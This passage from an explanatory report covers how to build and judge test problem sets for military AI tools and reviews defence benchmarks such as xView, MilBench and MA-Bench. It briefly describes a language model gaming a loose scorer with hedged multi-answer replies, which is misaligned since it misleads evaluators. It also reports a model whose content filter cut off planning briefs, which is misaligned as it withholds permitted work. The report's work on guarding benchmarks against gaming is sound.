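Premise 1 fails when the test problems don't represent the conditions of use. Before the invasion, Patriot's testing included a few intercept tests against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that had not appeared in the tests. A problem set can also fail because its reference answers are wrong or its scoring rule measures the wrong thing. ARLIS is a University of Maryland laboratory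 that works on security and intelligence. Its report on a 2021 workshop, *Should you Rely on That AI?* (2024), warns that speed and precision are easy to measure but often are not what matters most to a mission. It recommends matching the context of the test to the context of use, for example by testing in field exercises and war games.

Premise 2 fails when a test is too small to support the claim. Patriot intercepted all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged in 2003, but a system with a success rate of only 75% would intercept nine out of nine about one time in 13. The nine intercepts also gave no evidence of how often the system would mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

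Premise 3 can fail because of a software update, a new theatre, or the way people use the tool. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, describes AI systems for reading medical images that helped physicians identify cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection rates in clinical practice. One proposed explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Another possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Tate therefore counts a system as trustworthy only if its intended users will dependably use it correctly, a broader test than how well the system performs its own task.

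Premise 4 fails if operators never see the results, see only an average, or see the right figures and ignore them. The Patriot crews had the time and ability to examine the tracks, conclude that they were not missiles and stop the engagements, but they did not. Razin and Alexander attribute this to training that had taught the crews to trust the system rather than question unusual information, though many other factors contributed. Better test results would not have been enough without different training. Tate says more generally that data alone do not produce appropriate trust, which also depends on the interface, training and familiarity with the system. Experiments have tested how far test results can change operators' reliance.

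Operators' own records of the tool in use can partly make up for a weak premise. Jacovi and colleagues regard such data as the most realistic evidence of how a model behaves. But nobody controls which cases come up, so an analyst in the desert could collect a thousand alerts without learning how the tool performs in snow. The correct answer for a case may also never become known.

### Who should define trust?

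Plummer (2025) argues in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* that operators should set the decisive standard. Plummer is a former Army officer and defence official who now works for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In his view, whoever defines "trustworthy" decides what the Pentagon pays for. Engineers would spend the money on security and laboratory testing, lawyers on explanations and human approval, and operators on tools that are easy to use and survive field conditions. He warns that the Pentagon tends to favour whatever is easiest to measure and defend in a programme review, and recalls radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field.

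He proposes four questions for judging a tool:

- Does it work when communications are disrupted or slow?
- Does it reduce the operator's mental workload?
- Can a command post connect it to other systems without an engineer?
- When it fails, does it fail gracefully?

Plummer wants Congress to require an "operator trust assessment" before an AI system enters production or operational use. He would also make the head of CDAO a "trust arbiter" who reports directly to the defense secretary and settles conflicts between the definitions.

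Operators know things that the other groups don't. In the ammunition convoy example, the analysts knew that civilian lorries mattered. Participants in the ARLIS workshop complained that developers often treat the operator as an afterthought.

Liking a tool is not evidence that it works. Plummer writes that, under the operators' definition, adoption and diffusion would measure trustworthiness. But people also adopt a tool because its interface is pleasant, they have orders to use it, or its predecessor is gone. The department's count of 1.5 million AI users does not show how often the tools are right. Jacovi and colleagues cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving the doctors' accuracy. Analysts can tell within a week whether the vehicle detector is slow or awkward, but not that it misses a fifth of the vehicles.

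Razin, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Alexander, of DOT&E, add that designers should not try to maximise trust, because the result is overtrust, although vendors have a commercial interest in doing so. The paper's civilian example is Tesla, which was the most trusted developer of self-driving cars in early 2022 while its vehicles accounted for 91% of crashes related to self-driving. That share is weak evidence without a count of how many miles each maker's cars drove. The Patriot case is stronger evidence, because the operators' confidence contributed directly to the deaths.

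The two sides are closer than Plummer's title suggests. He would weigh the operators' assessment against other criteria, including operational testing, and trials could answer most of his four questions. The main disagreement is over his proposal that programmes should advance on the basis of "demonstrated operator confidence". The reply is more convincing on that point. Operators are well placed to choose the problems, describe the conditions, explain which errors hurt the mission and reject a tool they cannot work with, but finding out how often the tool is correct requires measurement.

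Measuring operators' trust is still useful if someone compares it with the tool's performance. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* describes a survey of trust in AI weapon systems, part of a research programme whose members joined soldiers on exercises. If analysts in the snowbound cell reported high trust in the detector on such a survey, but only 40% of its alerts were correct, their commander would know that the analysts needed better training and would have no reason to let them skip the checks.

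## Building a problem set from an operator's task

Test problems that resemble an analyst's work start from her daily tasks and produce a number she can use. A poor choice at any stage of building them can make that number misleading.

In March 2026 DIU and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, asked companies for a method of creating government benchmarks as part of a programme called MYSTIC DEPOT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* lists what the method had to cover: eliciting requirements, breaking down tasks, designing inputs, developing scoring criteria, establishing baselines, validation, maintenance and "gaming resistance". DIU and ODNI also asked for an evaluation harness, which is software that connects to an AI model, gives it the problems, scores its answers and reports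 the results.

The harness had to run on unclassified computers, in classified clouds and on air-gapped machines, which have no outside connection. It also had to simulate failing networks in a repeatable way, attack models with hostile prompts, and compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. Peck, a Defense News correspondent, quotes a requirement that the evaluation give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". The agencies intended to use one harness across many programmes. Sharing the software that runs the tests is sensible, but the problems have to be more specific, because an imagery analyst and a logistics planner have few tasks in common.

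Neither agency appears to have announced an award or a result by early December 2026. Bids were due on 24 March, and the Defense Innovation Unit often makes awards within 60 to 90 days, according to its *Open Solicitations* page. On that schedule, an award would have come by late June. The agencies may have made one without publicising it, since part of the work concerns top secret workflows. MYSTIC DEPOT is evidence of what the government wants from a problem set, but not yet evidence that any supplier can deliver it.

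### From the operator's need to measurable tasks

Builders start by finding out what decisions operators make with a tool's output. They can ask which decision follows an alert, how soon it has to be made, and which recent mistake did the most harm. They should also watch the work, because people often describe the official procedure rather than what they do. Suppose the analysts in the invented cell ask for a better vehicle detector. After a few mornings beside them, the builders notice that the analysts count the lorries on two roads and telephone brigade headquarters when the count jumps. The problem set therefore needs to test how accurately the detector counts lorries, and the exact outline of each lorry hardly matters.

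US Transportation Command, which moves American forces and supplies, gave technical staff this kind of access during the Iran war. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes how they worked next to operators and built app prototypes for them. People who write test problems could learn about the work in the same way. Pentagon policy does not make such contact routine. GAO compared the department's test policies with leading practices such as involving testers early and collecting users' feedback repeatedly. The policies for software and urgent purchases contained some of these practices, but those for major weapon programmes largely did not.

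The builders then break the mission into tasks that they can measure. Porter, Bieber and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, describe any test as a choice of four things: the tasks, a measurable outcome for each task, the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and the test points that allow conclusions across those conditions. In their view AI leaves these steps unchanged but makes the usual techniques for carrying them out less effective. For the cell, the tasks and outcomes might be:

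| Task | Measurable outcome |
|---|---|
| Find vehicles on the two roads | Precision and recall |
| Tell lorries from armoured vehicles | Share of detected vehicles given the right type |
| Count the lorries on each road every morning | Difference from the true count |
| Warn of a surge in traffic | Share of surges reported within 30 minutes, and false warnings per month |

Separate scores help engineers locate a fault, but they can be good even when the mission fails. Suppose two detectors each miss 21% of lorries, so they have the same recall. One misses lorries at random, so its count is too low by roughly the same proportion every day and a surge still stands out. The other mostly misses lorries that drive close together, so it undercounts the convoys the cell is looking for. To tell the detectors apart, the set must include some complete problems, such as a whole morning's imagery with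 a surge in it.

### Choosing the conditions

The builders next list the conditions that could change the result. Suppose that analysts and sensor engineers settle on four factors with three levels each:

- weather: clear, dust or snow
- terrain: open ground, forest or town
- sensor angle: overhead, slanted or low
- concealment: none, half hidden or under netting

These make 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. At 100 images each, the set would need 8,100 images, many of them of scenes that rarely occur. Testers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. They reason that many failures need only one or two conditions to coincide. Nine combinations are enough:

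| | Weather | Terrain | Sensor angle | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Open | Overhead | None |
| 2 | Clear | Forest | Slanted | Half hidden |
| 3 | Clear | Town | Low | Netting |
| 4 | Dust | Open | Slanted | Netting |
| 5 | Dust | Forest | Low | None |
| 6 | Dust | Town | Overhead | Half hidden |
| 7 | Snow | Open | Low | Half hidden |
| 8 | Snow | Forest | Overhead | Netting |
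| 9 | Snow | Town | Slanted | None |

Four factors can be paired in six ways, and each pairing has nine combinations of levels, which makes 54 pairs of levels to cover. Each row covers six of them, so at least nine rows are needed, and nine rows can cover every pair exactly once.

The nine rows leave 72 of the 81 full combinations untested and cover only 36 of the 108 three-way combinations. Snow occurs with forest in row 8, snow with a half-hidden vehicle in row 7, and forest with a half-hidden vehicle in row 2, but no row has all three. If snow-laden branches break up the outline of a half-hidden lorry, the detector could pass every row and still miss that lorry. A failure can also be hard to trace. If the detector fails only in row 8, any of that row's six pairs could be responsible, because none of them appears in another row. The testers would have to change one factor at a time, perhaps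 starting by removing the netting.

Pairwise coverage also doesn't precisely estimate how often the detector is right. With one image per row, a correct detection in a snowy forest is only a single success. Even with hundreds of images per row, the overall score would reflect an unrealistic mix of weather, because each kind fills a third of the rows. If the invented detector's alerts came equally from clear weather (95% correct), dust (70%) and snow (40%), about 68% of them would be correct. A cell that gets 80% of its alerts in clear weather, 15% in dust and 5% in snow would find 88.5% of them correct.

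That second mix is part of the cell's operational profile, which is the set of tasks and conditions the tool is used for and how often each occurs. Builders therefore need a sample that matches the profile to estimate reliability, and a coverage set to look for failures in conditions the sample would rarely include. They should report the two results separately.

### Collecting the inputs

Archived imagery, the obvious source, contains only what somebody chose to keep. If the cell saved only the images on which its old detector raised an alert, the archive lacks the vehicles that detector missed. A new detector with the same weakness would then appear to have excellent recall. The builders can avoid this by drawing tiles at random, including empty ones, from complete days of imagery and having people search the tiles for vehicles.

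Similar images can make a set look larger than it is. A thousand video frames of one convoy mostly test whether the detector can recognise that convoy. If some of those frames are in the training data and others are in the test, a detector can score well by memorising the scene, even though no image appears in both. Builders reduce this risk by assigning all the images from a given road or day to either training or testing.

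When real examples of a condition are rare, a unit can stage them, for instance by parking its own lorries under netting in a snowy forest and photographing them. Everyone then knows how many lorries there are and where they stand, but friendly troops may not hide vehicles as the enemy does. Simulation has the same weakness, but it is better for some conditions. For example, a tester can simulate an identical loss of network connection for every tool, which would be nearly impossible in the field.

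### Establishing ground truth

Sometimes nobody knows whether a blurred shape on an operational image was a lorry. Builders can look for later evidence, such as a sharper image taken the next day, data from another sensor or a patrol's report. They should not simply drop the cases that remain unresolved, because these are often the hardest. Suppose the detector raised 400 alerts, and later evidence settled 250 of them, of which 225 were correct. Its precision on the settled alerts is 90%. Its precision on all 400 could be anywhere from 56% (225 of 400), if every unresolved alert was false, to 94% (375 of 400), if every one was correct. Without evidence about the other 150 alerts, builders should report that range.

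Sometimes the answer exists but is classified. A human source may have reported that a barn held a missile launcher, and marking the barn as a launcher site in a widely shared problem set could expose the source. The builders can keep the set on a classified network and release only total scores. A vendor who submits twice, changing one answer, can still learn from the new total whether that answer was right. Limiting submissions and rounding the scores make this harder. The builders can also make an unclassified substitute from exercise imagery. Someone with access to both sets should then run several tools on each and check that the tools rank in the same order.

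For other problems, expert opinion is the only available reference, and experts disagree. Simple agreement rates can hide how much. Suppose two analysts each search 1,000 tiles and mark 50 as containing a vehicle, but have only 30 marked tiles in common. They agree on 96% of all tiles, because most are empty. Of the 70 tiles that at least one of them marked, they agree on only 43%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

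κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each marked 5% of tiles at random would agree on 90.5% of them (0.05² + 0.95²). An observed agreement of 96% therefore gives a kappa of (0.96 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The builders' next step depends on why the analysts disagreed. If one of them was careless, a third analyst can settle the case. If the marking instructions did not cover burnt-out lorries, the builders should rewrite them and have the images marked again. If the image itself is ambiguous, forcing a majority answer would make the reference look more certain than it is. The builders could label the tile "undetermined" and score it separately, or record that three of five experts saw a vehicle and test whether the tool's confidence is similarly moderate.

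Target rankings and staff plans often have several acceptable answers. A panel of qualified officers can list the answers that at least one of them would defend, and the scorer can count an answer as wrong only if the whole panel rejects it. Otherwise, a tool can score better by copying one officer's preferences.

### Writing the scoring rule

A scoring rule for a detector has to define what counts as finding a vehicle. A common rule divides the area shared by the detector's box and the reference box by the total area the two cover. This ratio, called intersection over union, often has to reach 0.5 for a detection to count. A lorry might measure 12 by 5 pixels in a satellite image with half-metre pixels. If the detector draws a box of the right size but one metre (two pixels) too far to the right and one metre too low, the boxes share 10 × 3 = 30 pixels and together cover 90. The ratio is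 then 0.33, so the scorer records both a miss and a false alarm, even though the box would satisfy an analyst who is counting lorries. The same error on a ship 200 pixels long and 80 wide would give a ratio of 0.93. For the cell's task, a better rule might accept any box whose centre lies on the lorry.

The rule also has to give each kind of error a weight. Lowering the alert threshold in the earlier example cut the detector's misses from 25 to 5 but raised its false alarms from 5 to 80. If one miss does as much harm as *w* false alarms, the total harm is 25*w* + 5 at the original threshold and 5*w* + 80 at the lower one. The lower threshold is better when *w* is above 3.75. Analysts hunting for missile launchers might put *w* at 20, and those tracking routine traffic might put it at 2. The builders should get *w* from the operators and their commander before anyone sees a tool's results,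 so that nobody can choose a weight that favours a preferred product.

### Measuring the baselines

A recall of 79% needs baselines for comparison. One is a trivial strategy, such as never raising an alert, which would be right on 98.8% of tiles in the earlier example. Another is a simple program that flags anything new since yesterday's image. If this program finds nearly as many lorries as the learned detector, either the detector adds little or the problems are too easy to show what it adds.

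Executive Gov reports that MYSTIC DEPOT's benchmarks should establish fair baselines using open models. Anyone with permission to use the problems can download an open model, keep a fixed copy and run it again years later. A commercial model hosted by its vendor may have changed or disappeared by then.

Human baselines depend heavily on working conditions. Suppose unaided analysts find 70 of the 120 vehicles in half an hour and 110 in a full day. The detector, which finds 95, does better than analysts given half an hour but worse than those given a full day. The builders should therefore give people the same images and time limit they have at work, and publish both with the score. Testing whether analysts do better with the detector than without it requires a separate experiment.

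Baselines can also show that a problem set no longer separates good tools from bad ones. MYSTIC DEPOT's benchmarks had to distinguish levels of performance, which a set cannot do if every tool scores 99% on it.

### Verifying the problem set

A problem set can itself be defective. Verification checks that its reference answers are correct, its problems are solvable, and its scorer accepts every right answer and rejects wrong ones.

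Wrong labels can bias scores as well as add noise, and they can put the best tools in the wrong order when those tools are nearly as good as the labels. Suppose the annotators overlooked 8 of the 120 vehicles in the day's imagery, and the detector found all 8. The scorer would count those 8 correct alerts as false alarms, so the detector's measured precision would fall from 95% to 87%. For the same reason, a perfect detector would have a measured precision of about 93%, while a detector that missed only those 8 vehicles would score 100%.

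Builders can look for label errors by having experts review every problem where several good tools agree on an answer that differs from the reference answer. This finds the worst errors with little effort, but it misses errors that the tools and annotators share. For a fairer estimate of the error rate, builders can have people who cannot see the original answers relabel a random sample of the full set.

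Builders can check that problems are solvable by giving them to experts who did not write them, with only the inputs that the tool will receive. If an image shows a lorry as a smudge three pixels long, nobody can tell from it whether the lorry carries ammunition or food. The problem's writer may know the answer from another source, but the tool could only guess.

Scorers fail most often on written answers. Suppose a language model is asked when a convoy left, and the reference answer is "0600Z", military notation for 6 a.m. UTC. A scorer that requires an exact match will reject "6 a.m. UTC". One that searches for "0600Z" will accept "The convoy had not left by 0600Z". Before using a scorer, the builders should test it on the reference answers, blank answers, correct answers worded differently, and wrong answers that contain the expected terms. If a second language model marks the answers,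 they should also compare its marks with those of human experts.

### Validating the problem set

Validating a problem set means checking whether its problems cover the operator's task and whether scores on them predict performance on the mission. A set can pass every check on its labels and scorer and still fail validation. Test designers usually distinguish content, construct and predictive validity.

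Content validity means that the problems cover the task. A set for testing summaries would lack it if every source document were a two-page report in English, but the staff officers who use the tool mostly receive 40-page files in rough translation. General benchmarks can also lack content validity when they are used as evidence about a particular job. War on the Rocks cites HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models give invented answers to roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions. Those figures justify caution about asking such a model for facts, but they are weak evidence of how often it would insert a false detail when summarising a report that the officer has supplied. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends prioritising problems built for a specific use over broad commercial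 measures, and creating separate problems for individual regional commands.

A score has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Suppose all the images with lorries come from an exercise in which soldiers parked the lorries on fresh gravel, and all the empty images come from ordinary roads. A detector could score 98% by recognising gravel. Even if the problems covered every kind of weather and terrain on the builders' list and every label were correct, the score would not measure the ability to find lorries. The builders could test for this by digitally removing the lorries from some images and checking whether the detector still raises alerts.

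Predictive validity means that tools with higher scores do better on the mission. Suppose three detectors score 94%, 90% and 85% on the problem set. In an exercise, the cell reports 50% of traffic surges in time with the first, 70% with the second and 75% with the third. The problem set lacks predictive validity because it has no time limit, and the highest-scoring detector takes 40 minutes to process each batch of images on the cell's computers. The medical-imaging systems that Tate describes are a real example of this failure, since they helped in experiments but not in clinics.

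Predictive validity gives an operator the most direct reason to care about a score, but it is the hardest of the three to establish. Builders need several tools, a record of what happened when units used them, and a way to separate each tool's effect from the effects of the crew, the weather and the enemy. Exercises can supply part of this evidence. Until builders have it, their claim that a high score means good mission performance rests on their judgement that the problems resemble the work.

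### Secret problems and open scrutiny

Vendors have a strong incentive to raise their scores by any permitted means. They can train on the problems if they know them, and they may find a weakness in the scoring rule even if that is all they know. For example, if a scorer looks for the right word anywhere in the answer, a language model could earn credit by answering "possibly tanks, possibly lorries" to every question about vehicle types. Penalties for wrong alternatives would remove that advantage. The problem set's builders can find such loopholes by paying someone to get a high score without doing the task.

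Evaluators usually guard against training on the answers by withholding the problems from developers until after the test, or permanently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took this approach in a programme it launched in July 2026, which grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The first phase covers three civilian subjects: quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

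A NIST centre also worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions selected by experts and checked by reviewers with doctoral-level training. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, as saying that the company withheld the data because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Scale has an interest in this argument because it builds such tests, but the risk is real. The results also suggest that the set is hard enough to be useful. The roughly 30 leading models Scale tested were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%.

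Outsiders cannot find errors in a secret problem set. A vendor cannot show that a label was wrong, and an analyst cannot tell whether the images resemble those from her sector. Only the office that built the set can check it, and that office has little reason to publicize its mistakes. If the set is public, hundreds of users may report errors within weeks, but developers can train on it, either deliberately or because their training text is gathered from across the internet.

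Builders can get some of the benefits of both publishing and hiding a problem set by releasing the marking instructions, the mix of conditions, the scorer and a few dozen sample problems, and holding back the rest. They can let cleared reviewers from another organisation, including working operators, inspect the hidden part and publish the error rate they find. They can also draw the public and hidden problems at random from the same pool, which makes scores on the two parts comparable. If a tool then scores 92% on a large public part and 78% on an equally large hidden part, its developers probably trained it on the public problems, and 78% is the better estimate of its ability.

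Held-out problems stay secret only if the vendor cannot record them during the test. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives every question, so one evaluation may expose the whole set. Running the model inside a closed government network avoids this, which is one benefit of the air-gapped harness that DIU and ODNI requested. If a vendor will not hand over its model, the testers can treat the problems they used as exposed and write new ones for the next test.

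### Maintaining the set

A problem set becomes less useful over time as some problems leak, some become too easy, and others describe equipment or tactics that the enemy has abandoned. Builders should replace these problems and add new ones based on failures that operators report, such as a detector missing a convoy under a new kind of netting. They should avoid drawing most of the set from one detector's past failures, because that would make that detector look worse than its competitors.

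Every change to the problem set also means that new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. If one detector scored 88% on last year's version and another scores 85% on this year's, which contains 50 harder images, the scores don't show which detector is better. The builders should number each version and run the older detector again on the new one. If they no longer have the older detector, they can at least rerun the fixed open models they used as baselines to measure how much harder the set has become.

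Someone has to be responsible for this work for as long as people rely on the scores. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that CDAO keep a central repository of benchmarks and results, so that units can reuse each other's problems and track how tools change. It also recommends that the department study how often to retest fielded tools, because experts have not agreed on an interval.

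## What existing defence and intelligence problem sets measure

Few public problem sets cover military or intelligence work. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* reports that benchmarking studies on language models rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, and that only about 2% concerned defence. Most of the defence benchmarks covered text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity, leaving little on imagery, logistics or planning.

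The count is rough. CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank) describes its method only as "a simple search" of arXiv, a public repository of research papers, and gives no search terms. Such a search can pick up papers that only run an existing benchmark, and it misses classified problem sets and those that vendors keep private. Two per cent of 8,208 is about 164 papers, but nobody has shown how many of them contain new military problems.

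CSIS proposes a Defense Benchmarking Suite, for which universities, non-profits, companies and government would build test cases together. It would measure "uplift", meaning how much better people do a task with a tool than without it. CSIS also wants realistic test environments, shared evaluation standards and a permanent repository of benchmarks. The announcement included no test problems or results. The Pentagon had already started a smaller pilot with the company Scale AI in February 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

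### Satellite imagery: xView and xView2

xView stands for the work of an imagery analyst who searches satellite pictures for objects. The Defense Innovation Unit, under its earlier name, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency released it in 2018. Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018), in *xView*, describe about a million labelled objects in 60 classes, spread over 1,400 square kilometres of imagery in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres. The classes include cargo trucks, excavators and oil tankers, but none of the seven parent categories is specifically military.

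Trained annotators at a single facility drew the boxes, and colleagues and supervisors reviewed them. In the final check, experts, including professional imagery analysts, labelled six one-kilometre squares from each batch themselves. A batch passed if at least 75% of the annotators' boxes matched an expert's box and the annotators had found at least 95% of the experts' objects. In a batch that just met both thresholds, a detector that reproduced the experts' boxes exactly would have a recall of 75% against the published labels.

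The score is mean average precision, which averages a detector's precision over all levels of recall for each class, then takes the mean across the 60 classes. The best of three baseline detectors scored 0.26 out of 1. Modern detectors may do much better, but the differences between classes are still instructive. The baselines did well on aircraft, which mostly stand on plain runways, but scored below 0.01 on pickup trucks despite more than 1,000 labelled examples. Every class has equal weight in the mean, so an analyst who counts trucks should ask for the truck scores rather than the overall score.

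Lam and colleagues also divided the data image by image, so one square of a port or city could end up in the training data and a neighbouring square in the test data. Researchers still use the set. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) notes that heavily overlapping labels and uneven class sizes, from hundreds of thousands of examples to fewer than 1,000, remain difficulties.

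xView2, a prize challenge from 2019, concerns disaster response. A system receives one satellite image from before a disaster and one from after it, finds the buildings and grades the damage to each on a four-level scale. Disaster-response experts helped to design the scale, according to *xBD* (2019), which presents the underlying data, and people labelled about 850,000 buildings with it.

*xFBD* (2022) gives the scoring rule:

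score = 0.3 × F1 for finding buildings + 0.7 × F1 for grading damage

A hypothetical system with 0.86 on the first part and 0.70 on the second would score about 0.75 overall. The scorer compares pixels, not buildings, so one warehouse with the roof area of 50 houses counts as much as all 50. A rescue team looking for families in collapsed homes would probably prefer to count buildings.

The larger problem is that the 933 pairs of test images come from events that also appear in the training data, as *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024) points out. A high score therefore shows that a system can grade more buildings from a disaster it was trained on, but responders need it to grade buildings after new disasters. *Towards Label-Efficient Geospatial Foundation Model Adaptation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) changes the task by merging the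 four damage levels into "damaged" and "undamaged", so its scores cannot be compared with those from the original challenge.

### Military knowledge: MilBench and EdgeRunner's tests

MilBench tests how well a language model knows the US Army's language and doctrine. An Army research centre built it while training its own TRACLM models on more than 4,300 unclassified Army documents. The closest operator task is a soldier asking a question about doctrine, but most of the problems look quite different. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes four sets of 10,000 language exercises, such as judging whether one sentence follows another or filling in a missing word. The fifth set has 577 multiple-choice questions from courses at West Point and the Army's staff college.

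To mark an answer, the software takes the five tokens (words or parts of words) the model rates most likely to come next, discards any that are not valid options, and counts the most likely of the rest as the model's answer. This is quick and needs no human marker, but it tests only whether the model can pick the right letter, not whether it can write an explanation that a soldier could follow.

The results from 2024, now history, depend heavily on the exercise:

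| Model | Course questions | Does this sentence follow? |
|---|---|---|
| TRACLM version 3 (trained on Army text) | 69.9% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B (general, similar origin) | 60.8% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3 8B (general, newer) | 72.9% | 59.5% |

Special training on Army material seems to have helped TRACLM, which beat the comparable Mistral model on both the course questions and the sentence exercise. Llama, without such training, did slightly better than TRACLM on the course questions, but its lead of about 17 questions could be chance. TRACLM's 26-point lead over Llama on the sentence exercise is far too large to be chance, but it mostly reflects familiarity with Army prose, which is of little use to an officer who wants a correct answer.

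Ruiz and Sell also list defects in the problems. Some course questions refer to a passage that is missing from the set, and some sentences contain garbled text. The Army keeps MilBench closed, but the staff-college questions came from online study guides, so some models may have been trained on them.

EdgeRunner AI, which sells models that run on military laptops without a network connection, wrote four test sets. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) uses them to compare the company's model with GPT-5, then one of the strongest commercial models. Each problem is a question a service member might ask, with a reference answer from official doctrine. A former Army cyber specialist wrote the cyber set from scratch. AI helped produce the questions and answers in the other three, and three Army officers checked them. One of those three sets is for combat medics, but the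 description of the officers mentions special missions experience and no medical training.

Another language model marks the answers. The company withholds the absolute scores and publishes only how many more or fewer errors its model made than GPT-5. With both models at their medium reasoning setting, the results were:

| Test set | Questions | EdgeRunner's errors compared with GPT-5's | Statistically significant? |
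|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms (mainly infantry) | 180 | 27% fewer | No |
| Combat medic | 446 | 32% more | No |
| Cyber | 142 | 39% more | No |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% fewer | Yes |

FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that their model matches or exceeds GPT-5 in all but two of 12 comparisons across three reasoning settings. It won three, tied seven and lost two. A tie means only that the test did not detect a difference. On the cyber set, 39% more errors counted as a tie because 142 questions are too few to rule out chance. GPT-5 clearly won the medical set at the high reasoning setting.

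Relative errors also leave out what an operator most needs. If GPT-5 gets 2% of medical questions wrong, 32% more errors means 2.6%. If it gets 20% wrong, the figure is 26.4%. A medic might accept the first error rate but not the second, and the published numbers fit either. (US service members and civil servants can ask the company to let them audit the data.)

The company used versions of one automated process to write both its training questions and three of its tests. It used different instructions for each and removed close duplicates, but its model was still trained on questions similar in style to the tests, and GPT-5 was not. *SALUTE* (2026) raises a similar concern because its developers' model beat two versions of a general model on all eight doctrine and news tasks, which the developers also wrote. Developers who build both the model and the test can favour their model without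 intending to, because both reflect the same idea of what matters.

### Staff planning: MA-Bench

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work for Scale AI, comes much closer to a whole piece of staff work. It tests mission analysis, the stage of planning when a staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a solution. The model reads ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis, including orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. Some reports are unconfirmed and some figures conflict. The model then writes a brief of up to 3,000 words.

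No single brief is correct, so planning experts wrote a checklist for each of the ten scenarios, 1,257 items in all. In one scenario, the United States is protecting Cuban civilians while also preparing plans for regime change that it has not approved. One item asks whether the brief recognises the tension between the two. Items carry weights of 2, 5 or 9 by importance, and listed mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, cost 5 or 9:

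score = (weight of requirements met − weight of mistakes made) / total weight of requirements

If the requirements in a scenario have a total weight of 100, a brief that meets requirements worth 60 of that weight and makes one mistake of each kind scores (60 − 14)/100, or 0.46.

In October 2026 the best of 20 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right and had a weighted score of 0.57. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, briefs met 58% of the requirements stated outright in a single document, 49% of those that combine several facts and 33% of those the planner has to infer. At least 60% of the failures on requirements were plain omissions. An officer who checks such a brief only for incorrect statements will therefore miss most of its faults, and also needs to look for missing information.

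OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the fewest listed mistakes, about three per brief, but came fifth on coverage. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off every brief in one scenario and four of five in another. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues count those as poor briefs, which is reasonable because a staff in a crisis would have received an incomplete document.

A language model marks the briefs without seeing the source documents. To check its marking, four qualified planners marked 190 of the same items. The planners often disagreed with each other (a kappa of 0.42), and where they had a majority view, the model matched it on 78% of items. Agreement was much lower on the most serious mistakes (a kappa of 0.21), so the mistake counts are less reliable than the coverage figures.

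The main thing missing is a human baseline. A planning team needs a week or more to write such a brief, and nobody wrote any for the comparison, so 62% could be well below a competent staff's result or close to it. Scale AI has also published the scenarios and checklists, so later models may train on them.

### Sets that test conduct

Some problem sets measure a model's tendencies rather than its knowledge. CSIS's Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark presents models with international crises and records whether they lean towards escalation or cooperation. Escalation is sometimes the right choice, so the rate at which a model recommends it does not measure how often the model is correct. A staff officer could use the result as a warning about which way a model's advice may be slanted.

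*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) has a firmer basis for its answers because it draws its 519 prompts from the law of war, rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. It tested 21 commercial models for accuracy and refusals and found critical gaps. *WARBENCH* (2026) uses 136 tactical scenarios from wars since 1945 and reports severe gaps in nine leading models. Scenarios based on real battles are realistic, but a model's training data may include the outcomes.

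### Why forecasting questions are different

In all these sets, people decide the right answer before the test. Their answer may be wrong, or may reflect only what a document claims. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), for example, has 5,525 questions with answers taken from 415 geopolitical and intelligence reports. A model that repeats a report's mistaken judgement would be marked correct.

Later events determine the answer to a forecasting question. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran its best-known forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities for the kind of questions intelligence analysts face, such as whether a government would fall by a certain date. Nobody could leak the answers, because they did not exist when participants made their forecasts.

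A common scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *f* and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and lower is better. The rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the true chance is *p*, the score she should expect is

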